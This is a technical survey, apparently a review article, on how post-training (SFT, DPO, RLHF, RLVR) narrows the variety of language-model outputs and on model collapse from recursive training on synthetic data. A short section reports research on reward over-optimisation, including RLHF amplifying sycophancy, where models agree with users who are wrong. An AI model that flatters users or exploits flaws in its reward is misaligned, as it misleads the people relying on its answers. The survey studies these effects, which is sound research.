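$$P^* = \frac{P\, e^{1/\beta}}{P\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - P}$$

This is never lower than $P$, so pass@k should rise or stay the same for every $k$. A lower pass@k means that training did not reach the optimum or that its effects generalized poorly to new problems.

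*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports that reward training narrows a model's answers even on problems it has not solved. Every attempt at such a problem earns a reward of zero, so the narrowing probably spread from other problems, because the same network answers them all.

A more direct test is to count different correct solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a set of problems that each have several correct solutions. It covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, Python programs, algebra and choosing ingredients under constraints. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it represents, so a reworded solution does not count as a different one. Each domain has five difficulty levels, with 384 training and 128 test problems per level.

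The main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions:

$$\mathrm{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. This is 1 minus the collision probability among correct answers. It therefore does not fall merely because a model makes fewer mistakes, and it would stay the same if training reached the KL-regularised optimum.

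The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms in all five domains, using five random seeds for each combination. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the number of Python test problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22, out of 128. The researchers attribute the decline to a feedback loop during training, since the binary reward itself does not favour concentration.

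They also tested seven commercial and open-weight frontier models without training them. On the first three levels, these models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, but their average PCMD was only 0.23, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common solutions. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.57, although it answered only 27% of its prompts.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 128 graph-colouring problems eight times. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts per problem did not recover most of the known solutions. In Python, those attempts produced between one and four different solutions per problem on average, out of several hundred. The models use few of the available solutions, but without a comparison with their base models, these results don't establish whether RLVR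 caused this.

Narrowing is common under reward training, but its size depends on the task and the measure. One of the 15 comparisons showed no decline. In a separate test by GX-Chen and colleagues, reward training on open-ended questions lowered a measure of semantic variety in Qwen3-1.7B from 0.220 to about 0.193, but raised the variety of its wording. The average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 or 3.88, depending on the algorithm, which is well within the margin of error.

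d'Aliberti and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty on a smaller model. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but solved fewer problems within eight attempts. On average, it did worse than their own method, which keeps training on stored examples of each solution. But in the Python and ingredient tasks, the starting model was varied enough for the KL penalty to do better.

### Narrow answers and flawed rewards

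In all these RLVR experiments, the reward correctly identified good answers. Over-optimisation is a different problem, in which a model's reward keeps rising because the model exploits errors in it, while the quality of its answers falls.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one example, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If the people who compare answers favour agreement, the reward model can learn that preference. The paper proves that further optimisation strengthens this tendency when answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward answers.

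The earlier table also describes this case. Suppose A is a reply that corrects the user, B is one that wrongly agrees, and a flawed reward model gives B an extra 0.1. With the usual penalty, the probability of a correction falls from 0.8 in the reference policy to 0.35 at a $\beta$ of 0.05 and 0.0002 at a $\beta$ of 0.01, so the model gets worse as training optimises this reward more fully.

Narrowing and over-optimisation can occur separately. A model could flatter its users in many different ways, or give everyone the same excellent answer. An independent check of quality helps tell the two problems apart, because quality falls when a model exploits a flawed reward but can hold steady or improve when a model only narrows. A corrected reward would no longer favour flattery, but it would not by itself make rare good answers more common.

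Typicality bias is raters' preference for familiar text. A reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly will reproduce this bias, so its reward is a flawed measure of how useful an answer is. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more preference data does not remove the bias.

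## Where in post-training variety is lost

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether a model's answers become less varied during RLHF, the stage where developers apply reward training. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model, to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. These results are why people usually suspect RLHF when a model's answers lose variety.

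To help isolate the cause, the researchers also tested a method without reinforcement learning. They had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. These summaries varied across posts at least about as much as ordinary SFT summaries, so the reward model's preferences alone don't explain the loss of variety across posts. Strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the model trained with reinforcement learning close to the more varied SFT model, reduced variety further.

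The result is more limited than its reputation suggests. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, not with the base model, so they could not tell how much variety SFT had already removed. On a second task, following general instructions, their initial experiments showed no meaningful difference in variety between the two models. They suspected this was because their measures suit short texts and the RLHF answers were longer. Alternatively, SFT may have left little variety to lose, because its examples for this task all came from one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

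Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward training affect token-level variety and the variety of whole outputs differently. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, on a story-writing task. It was 2.35 after SFT and fell by similar amounts after further training with either DPO (2.17) or PPO (2.19), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kirk and colleagues used.

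### Three lineages from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that these studies disagreed because their training data differed. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the versions from every training stage. All 13 have 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the rest belong to three lineages:

- *Think* models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR follow.
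- *Instruct* models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their SFT data come from a broader range of sources.
- *RL-Zero* models skip SFT and DPO. Six versions received reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, story writing and contested questions. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

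| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

In the Think lineage, all of the net loss of variety came from SFT. DPO still removed about a tenth of the variety that remained in Think, and more than a third of what remained in Instruct. A late stage can remove only what earlier stages have left, so the Think result doesn't show that DPO is harmless.

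We don't know from the 38% loss for Instruct what its data would have done to the base model, because Instruct's SFT began from the Think model that had already been through SFT. That model had lost 62% of the base variety, and training on Instruct's data brought the loss down to 38%. Semantic distance rose on 13 of the 15 tasks. The two datasets also differ in more than their number of sources, since Instruct's leaves out the reasoning and adds examples of using software tools. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that the loss "co-varies" with the data.

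The recovery shows that SFT can widen a model's range of answers as well as narrow it. Some of the added variety came from worse answers. On one set of news articles, an AI judge preferred the Think model's summaries to the reference summaries 97% of the time, but the Instruct model's only 20% of the time. Variety also rose among correct answers to algebra problems, where semantic distance increased from 0.05 to 0.11.

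RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it looks, because most of these models had changed little from the base model. They solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One model trained for longer on programming did learn a lot, solving two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Its answers overall were as varied as the base model's, but the semantic distance among correct programs fell from 0.12 to 0.07.

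### Similar answers in different words

Post-training mainly reduced variety in meaning. The average semantic distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of different answers among 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Wording, however, often became more varied. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.24 to 0.74 in Think while semantic distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. On school mathematics, Think's wording also became less varied.

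Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model's answers more alike. They started each of the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning block, so the models answered directly. They concluded that this restored no variety. Their figures support this on 12 of the 15 tasks, where the final Think model's semantic distance rose by less than 0.05 or fell. On the three summarisation tasks, semantic distance roughly doubled, but the summaries got much worse. On the news articles mentioned above, the final model's win rate against the reference summaries dropped from 98% to 50%. The extra variety looks more like unreliability than a recovered range of good summaries.

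Switching off the reasoning is therefore not an easy way to restore variety. The test covers only final answers, so it does not show whether the reasoning behind them varies.

### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

A model's answers become less varied when it stops giving wrong ones, but that variety isn't worth recovering. Karouzos and colleagues distinguish this from the loss of good alternatives by comparing the variety among all answers with the variety among only the correct ones.

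On HumanEval, the base model's semantic distance was 0.41 across all programs but only 0.12 across correct ones, so most of its variety lay in programs that failed. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as length limits, the two figures were 0.35 and 0.33. Wrong answers added almost nothing to variety there, so any large drop in variety had to come from correct answers.

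| Task | Share of the lost variety that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short Python problems) | Under 10% |

The exact split is uncertain because the researchers' published averages for each model imply higher shares than the ones reported on some tasks, about 63% for MBPP and 93% for IFEval. Either way, HumanEval has the lowest share and IFEval the highest.

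Even narrowing among correct answers can be harmless, since a user who needs one working program loses nothing if the model always writes the same one. The narrowing matters when someone samples repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 80%, while Think gained only 0.4 points. Think was still far more accurate, so it had little need of the extra attempts. On HumanEval, though, Think scored 88% to Instruct's 81% with one attempt, but 96% to Instruct's 98% with 16.

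*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* measures variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the paper, preference-tuned models retain more diversity among these outputs. This need not conflict with the losses above. Suppose a base model writes two good stories in 16 attempts, each with a different plot, and a tuned model writes 16 good stories with four plots between them. The tuned model's good stories are more alike, but they give a reader four plots to choose from instead of two.

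### Questions on which people disagree

On contested questions, a checker can't sort the lost answers into right and wrong. Think and Instruct both lost 78% of the base model's semantic distance on PRISM. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users that the researchers also treat as a test of plural values, Think lost 48% and Instruct lost 65%. RL-Zero models kept an average of 95% on PRISM and 89% on WildBench. Think also lost 79% on TruthfulQA, which the researchers discuss alongside these tasks, but TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so less variety on it is not in itself a loss of legitimate views.

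These losses matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, because one model answers many people who disagree with each other. If they all ask about a contested issue and get the same view, the model presents one side of a real disagreement as the answer. Quality ratings will not show this problem. An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' answers on PRISM to the base model's more than 90% of the time.

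Reward training can make a model almost always express a stance that only a small majority of raters prefer. Suppose 55% of raters prefer one of two stances. In the usual model of preferences, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the majority stance by $e^4$, or about 55. If the reference policy expressed each stance half the time, the optimal policy would express the minority stance less than 2% of the time.

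The PRISM figures don't show that this happened in Olmo 3. SFT had already removed most of the variety, and semantic distance doesn't show which views disappeared, because two answers can take opposite sides in similar language. When Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to look for contradictions between answers, Think's answers to PRISM still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. The researchers could not tell whether Think was expressing different stances or was just inconsistent.

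### A narrow default and lost steerability

These measurements all cover what a model says when nobody has asked it for a particular view. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes this default from *steerability*, the ability to adopt a view on request. The paper's example is an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Its default is narrow, but it can still suggest recipes that suit that user.

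To see whether training damages both, they used questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that reflect opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six such values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They also tested the models on topics absent from training.

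With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. They also became less steerable as training went on, increasingly giving the trained answer even when the researchers described the opposite view and told them to answer accordingly. Both effects appeared with all three methods. With RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability further.

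A model might fail to follow such an instruction because it refuses, or because it no longer recognises which answer fits the requested view. To check, the researchers asked each model which answer expressed that view. In most steering failures, the model also failed to recognise the answer, and refusal explained only a small share. The researchers then briefly trained the most affected Llama models on these recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their one-sided defaults.

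This shows that a narrow default and poor steerability don't always occur together, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. It does not prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability, because the two kinds of prompt were worded alike and practice on one may have carried over to the other. Steerability also lasted longer in free-form answers, where some models could still argue for the opposing option after they had stopped picking it. The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of real assistants train for many aims, so the experiment demonstrates a risk but doesn't measure how steerable current assistants are.

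### What the SFT data pass on

Dierking and colleagues produced narrow defaults with three different methods by giving each one-sided data. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested the role of SFT data more directly. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model separately on sets of about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal proportions. The fewer topics the training stories covered, the fewer the model wrote about. The same happened when they varied the narrators' personas. Because the dataset size and method stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that narrow SFT data cause narrow output.

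It also explains why more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied in another test by Springer and colleagues, although more data had brought Skobelev and colleagues' models closer to the right amount of variety. For their test, Springer and colleagues used a standard instruction dataset that was narrower than the pretraining data, rather than answers from the population that the model should match.

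Springer and colleagues then tried to separate what SFT teaches about how to answer from what it teaches about which content to choose. They pretrained models on text with short tags for features such as topic and location. During SFT, the models saw the tags for each answer but were almost never trained to predict them. When asked for a story, a model trained this way first generates its own tags, much as it did after pretraining, and then follows them.

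In their largest model, the entropy of story features was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after standard SFT, and 8.30 with this method. Accuracy on standard tests hardly changed. Both methods trained on the same responses, so learning to follow instructions does not require losing this much variety. Most of the loss under standard SFT came from copying the dataset's choices of content. When the researchers stopped the model from writing tags first, its entropy fell to 7.01, so the method preserved variety in the choice of tags but not in stories written directly.

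### Narrowness before post-training

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the problem to pretraining. They tested four models from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 families on 100 open-ended prompts and found that answers were already very similar after SFT and became only modestly more similar after DPO and RLVR. The similarity appears at the same stage as in the Think lineage, but they argue that SFT mostly reveals preferences the base model already has.

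The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that avoided the five topics they planned to test. The model still converged on one image for four of the topics. The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it used an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and often wrote that time is a river. Prompting alone could also make base models converge on the same answers.

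SFT can introduce preferences as well as amplify existing ones. Five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to make the model use it, and real SFT datasets can contain millions of examples. The experiment shows that diverse SFT data may not be enough to preserve variety, because a model can have strong preferences about topics the data never mention. It also complicates comparisons with base models. Some of a base model's apparent variety may come from continuing a prompt in many genres, and may shrink once the prompt makes clear that the model should act as an assistant.

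### Which claims about RLHF are claims about SFT data

A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant covers every stage of post-training, so it can't show what RLHF in particular did. Olmo 3 Think's answers became uniform during SFT on the answers of two other models, before preference training began. Most of the narrowing on contested questions also happened during SFT. On PRISM, Think had lost 75% of the base model's semantic distance by the end of SFT and 78% by the end of post-training.

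Claims are better supported when they compare a model immediately before and after reward or preference training. Examples include Kirk and colleagues' result for summaries, the effect of DPO on Instruct, and d'Aliberti and colleagues' finding that RLVR reduced the variety of correct solutions. Better SFT data would not remove the pressures that reward training adds, such as raters' preference for familiar text.

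Reward training may be partly responsible even for a loss attributed to SFT data. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which generated Think's examples, had already gone through reinforcement learning. If that training had narrowed their answers, SFT would have passed the narrowness on to Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues traced variety through the Olmo 3 checkpoints but not through the two teachers, so how much of the loss was inherited this way is unknown.

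## Training models on the output of earlier models

Olmo 3 Think learned from the answers of two other models, so it could pick up their lack of variety only once. Recursive degradation comes from repeatedly training new models on the output of earlier ones, so that small errors in each model add up.

### The loop and its three errors

Shumailov and colleagues describe the process as a loop:

1. Fit a model to a dataset.
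2. Draw a new dataset from the fitted model.
3. Fit the next model to the new dataset, and repeat.

They name three sources of error. *Statistical approximation error* comes from finite samples. If one story in 10,000 is about whaling, a sample of 1,000 stories has a 90% chance of containing none, which would leave the next model with no examples of whaling to learn from. *Functional expressivity error* arises when a model cannot represent its data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the second model can represent the first one's output exactly. *Functional approximation error* comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of objective, and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

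Statistical error alone is enough to degrade a chain of models, and it is the easiest to calculate.

### Early experiments with text and images

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process. In one version of the experiment, later generations trained only on generated text. In the other, their training data also included a random 10% of the original data.

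Fine-tuning on real text had lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised it again, but only slightly when the researchers kept 10% of the real data. The paper gives the rise without real data as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) interpret the curves in the 2023 version of the paper as rising at first, then falling back to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity.

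Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as well as text that the first model would almost never have produced. The models generated text with beam search, and Xie and Hu point out that decoding settings that favour probable text remove rare material from the data used to train the next model. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of finite samples.

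Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) ran similar loops with images in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. In one, they trained face-generating GANs on a dataset in which synthetic images accumulated alongside the original photographs. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower for better models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

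### Why the variance of a fitted curve disappears

The simplest case is a bell curve with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Each generation fits a mean and a variance to $n$ samples, and the next generation draws its $n$ samples from the fitted curve. With the usual unbiased estimate of the variance,

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{n}}\, Z_t, \qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2 = \sigma_t^2\, F_t$$

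Here $Z_t$ is a standard normal random variable, and $F_t$ is a chi-squared random variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, divided by $n-1$ so that its mean is 1.

Because the factor averages 1, the expected variance stays at $\sigma_0^2$ in every generation. But the factors multiply, so a rise and a fall of the same percentage do not cancel. If the variance rose by half in one generation and fell by half in the next, $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of it would remain. The average of $\ln F_t$ is therefore negative, about $-1/(n-1)$. The logarithm of the variance drifts downwards without limit, so the variance tends to zero on almost every run. In a typical run, the variance after $t$ generations is about $\sigma_0^2 e^{-t/(n-1)}$.

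Each generation moves the mean by a random step whose expected square is $\sigma_0^2/n$, so after $T$ generations the mean's expected squared error is $T\sigma_0^2/n$, which grows without limit.

Shumailov and colleagues measured the total error with the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, a version of the earth-mover distance. For two bell curves it is

$$W_2^2 = (\mu_T - \mu_0)^2 + (\sigma_T - \sigma_0)^2$$

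They proved that the expected distance tends to infinity while the fitted variance tends to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly attribute the divergence to the mean, since the variance term is bounded. As $\sigma_T$ approaches zero, the variance term approaches $\sigma_0^2$ on almost every run, and its expected value, $2\sigma_0^2 - 2\sigma_0\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_T]$, approaches $2\sigma_0^2$. Schaeffer and colleagues mistakenly write that this term tends to zero, which would require the fitted variance to return to its original value.

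The table gives the values for 100 samples per generation and an original variance of 1.

| Generations | Expected variance | Typical variance | Expected squared error of the mean | Expected variance term in $W_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.006 | 5 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 10 | 1.84 |

### Why the average and the typical run disagree

After 1,000 generations, the expected variance is still 1, but a typical run has almost no variance. The average stays at 1 because a very few runs end with an enormous variance.

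The same is true of the mean. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that on each run the mean settles at a finite value, since its steps shrink along with the variance. For large $n$, the final error in the mean, in units of $\sigma_0$, approximately follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Half of all runs end within 0.82 standard deviations of the true mean, but the distribution has infinite variance, so the expected squared error has no limit.

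Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, demonstrated the difference by simulation. They kept the mean known, estimated only the variance from 100 samples per generation, and ran the chain 10,000 times. The fitted variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 generations and in over 70% after 500. Over the same period, the average squared error of the variance rose above 12,000. A single run accounted for most of that average, because its variance exceeded 10,000, and squaring that and dividing by the 10,000 runs adds about 10,000 to the average.

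They argue that the typical run is a better guide than the average of thousands, because a developer trains only one chain of models. The variety in that chain would most likely disappear.

Larger samples slow the process. Suresh and colleagues proved that the chance of the standard deviation still exceeding $\epsilon$ after $k$ generations is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\, e^{-k/(4n-1)}$$

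so the number of generations needed for collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$. With a million samples per generation, the typical variance takes about 690,000 generations to halve.

Increasing the sample size from one generation to the next can keep the drift bounded. If the variance is known and generation $t$ uses $n_t$ samples, the squared error of the mean is proportional to $\sum 1/n_t$. This sum grows without limit if the sample size is constant, but stays below twice its first term if the sample size doubles each generation. Xu, He and Cheng showed that growth slightly faster than proportional to $t$ is enough if the estimate is unbiased. A biased estimate can need growth faster than $t^2$, because errors in the same direction add up instead of partly cancelling.

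### How long a rare outcome survives

A discrete distribution, such as a list of words with their frequencies, loses outcomes entirely. Each generation draws $D$ samples from the previous distribution and uses the observed proportions as its new probabilities. An outcome that doesn't appear among those samples gets a probability of zero and can never return, so eventually only one outcome remains. The probability that a given outcome is the one that remains equals its original share.

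This is the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, in which each member of a generation copies a randomly chosen member of the previous one. For two outcomes with starting shares $p$ and $1-p$, the standard approximation for the average time until one takes over is

$$T \approx -2D\,\big[p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

If two outcomes each start with probability 0.5, one takes over after about $2D \ln 2$, or $1.39D$, generations, where $D$ is the number of samples per generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, this takes about 1,390 generations.

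The expression in brackets is minus the entropy, so for two outcomes the time is $2D$ times the entropy. Schaeffer and colleagues state that the time is proportional to $D$ times the entropy for any number of outcomes, which would make it proportional to $D \ln N$ for $N$ equally likely ones. This cannot hold when $N$ is large, because the time is limited to about $2D$ however many outcomes there were at the start. If the samples of a late generation are traced back through the samples they were copied from, any two lines of descent merge with probability $1/D$ per generation, so $k$ lines take about $2D/(k(k-1))$ generations to become $k-1$. Adding these times from $D$ lines down to one gives just under $2D$. Once all samples descend from a single ancestor, they are all the same outcome.

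The general approximation respects this limit:

$$T \approx -2D \sum_i (1-p_i) \ln (1-p_i)$$

| Equally likely outcomes | Average time to total collapse | $2D$ × entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.39D$ | $1.39D$ |
| 10 | $1.90D$ | $4.61D$ |
| 1,000 | $2.00D$ | $13.8D$ |

The correction doesn't affect Schaeffer and colleagues' practical conclusion. They cite an estimate of about a quadrillion tokens of available text and argue that total collapse on that scale poses virtually no present threat. With $D$ that large, even $2D$ generations would be about two quadrillion. Tokens in the same article are not independent draws, so the effective $D$ is smaller, but hardly small enough to change the conclusion.

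Rare outcomes disappear far sooner. The chance that an outcome survives $k$ generations depends mainly on the number of times it occurred in the original data. Suresh and colleagues derived a formula for this chance, which gives:

| Occurrences in the original data | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

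The time it takes for a word to disappear is roughly proportional to its original count. The researchers tested their predictions on n-gram models, which choose each word from counts of short word sequences, by generating a million tokens per generation from a Wikipedia corpus. The predicted number of surviving words matched the results well, although the theory covers only single words drawn independently.

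Neural language models don't follow these formulas exactly. A counting model cannot produce anything absent from its last sample, whereas a neural network can combine what it has learned into sentences that were not in its training data. It can also make errors that a counting model would not.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

In all the calculations so far, each generation discards the old data and trains only on its predecessor's output, which researchers call "replace". In the alternative, "accumulate", each generation keeps all earlier data, including the original real data, and adds the new output. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accumulation is more realistic because older data stays on the internet after a model is trained.

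The difference is easy to calculate for the mean of a bell curve whose variance $\sigma^2$ is known. Suppose that each generation adds $n$ samples. After $t$ generations, a new batch makes up only $1/(t+1)$ of the enlarged dataset, so its random error moves the overall average by only $1/(t+1)$ of that error. The squared errors then add up to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{T^2}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

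| Generations | Replace | Accumulate | Real data only, $n$ new samples each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

The table gives the expected squared error in units of $\sigma^2/n$. When data accumulate, the error never rises more than 65% above its first value, even though the share of real data in the total shrinks toward zero.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar contrast for linear regression. The error of successive models grew in proportion to the number of generations under replace and stayed below a fixed limit under accumulate. They also found that accumulation prevented runaway degradation in several kinds of neural generative model. Dey and Donoho (2024) then showed that the factor $\pi^2/6$ extends beyond regression to a broad family of standard statistical models.

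*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the regression result requires each generation to add more samples than the model has coefficients. It also considers a pipeline that first uses the data to choose the model's variables. If synthetic data cause that step to drop a relevant variable, accumulating data for the later fit cannot correct the omission.

In the discrete example, accumulation also prevents total forgetting, because the original copies of a rare outcome never leave the dataset. But training on all the data takes more compute as the dataset grows. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared replacing data and accumulating data with a third scheme, in which data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample. The error under this scheme appears to level off, but no theory yet explained why. A fixed-size sample can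 miss a rare outcome even when the full dataset still contains it, so a stable average error doesn't guarantee that rare outcomes survive.

### The case against mixing in synthetic data

*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, is much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises its result as showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Strong Model Collapse* argues that mixing in real data does not generally solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

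Even a small share of data from an earlier model could stop a new model from improving as the dataset grows. If 10% of the training data always comes from the same flawed model, whose mean is too high by 1, the average of the whole dataset ends up too high by 0.1, no matter how much data there is. If the share is 0.1%, the average ends up too high by 0.001. Improvement stops in both cases, but the smaller error might not matter in practice.

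This result is compatible with the one for accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether synthetic data prevent the improvement that more real data would bring. The last table shows that the error does not grow without limit, but that synthetic data do prevent this improvement. After 10 generations, the error with accumulated data is only 1.55 times the original, but ten batches of real data would have reduced it to a tenth of the original. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports a stronger objection, that accumulation only delays collapse. If collapse means an error that grows forever, that objection is wrong for the simple models whose error has a proven limit.

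### Mixing in new real data without labels

The web keeps gaining both human and machine text, and developers often cannot tell them apart. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this situation for bell curves in any number of dimensions. Each new batch of data mixes real samples with samples from the latest model, and the next model learns from all the accumulated data, with no labels showing which samples are real.

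If a fraction $\alpha < 1$ of every new batch is synthetic, the fitted curve converges to the true one. The source of the synthetic data improves along with the estimate, so it has no fixed error to pass on, unlike the flawed model in the previous example.

Convergence can be extremely slow because only the real data in each batch pulls the estimate towards the truth, while the synthetic data pulls it towards its current value. If batches are equal in size and a fraction $\alpha$ of each is synthetic, the $t$-th batch has a weight of about $1/t$ and on average multiplies the remaining error by $1 - (1-\alpha)/t$. Over many batches the error shrinks like $t^{-(1-\alpha)}$ and its square like $t^{-2(1-\alpha)}$. When less than half of the new data is synthetic, sampling noise shrinks more slowly than this and determines the convergence rate.

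| Synthetic share of new data | Increase in total data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About $10^{15}$ times |
| 100% | The error never halves |

In the last case, accumulation without any new real data, they proved that the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its first value. The real share can even shrink towards zero without preventing convergence if it shrinks slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a real share of $1/\ln t$ shrinks slowly enough, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ shrinks too fast.

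These rates also imply that removing all synthetic data brings a limited gain if it makes up less than half of the new data. But in a simulation with a million samples and 90% to 95% synthetic data, perfect detection would have made the dataset as informative as one with about a thousand times as many real samples. Reliably detecting machine-made content remains an open problem.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Whenever the new data included some real images, FID stayed better than its starting value. With only synthetic additions, it never improved, but it did not get worse without limit. Contrary to the theory, when the synthetic share was large, FID stopped improving after a while instead of continuing to fall slowly. The researchers suspect that their simple model and training method caused this, but the mismatch means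 that convergence for bell curves does not guarantee convergence for neural networks.

### Filtering synthetic data with a verifier

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes between limiting degradation, where later models level off at a quality below the first model's, and preventing it, where they stay at least as good as the first. Keeping the old data can limit degradation. Until then, preventing it had required new information from outside the loop, either fresh real data or a verifier to select which synthetic examples to keep.

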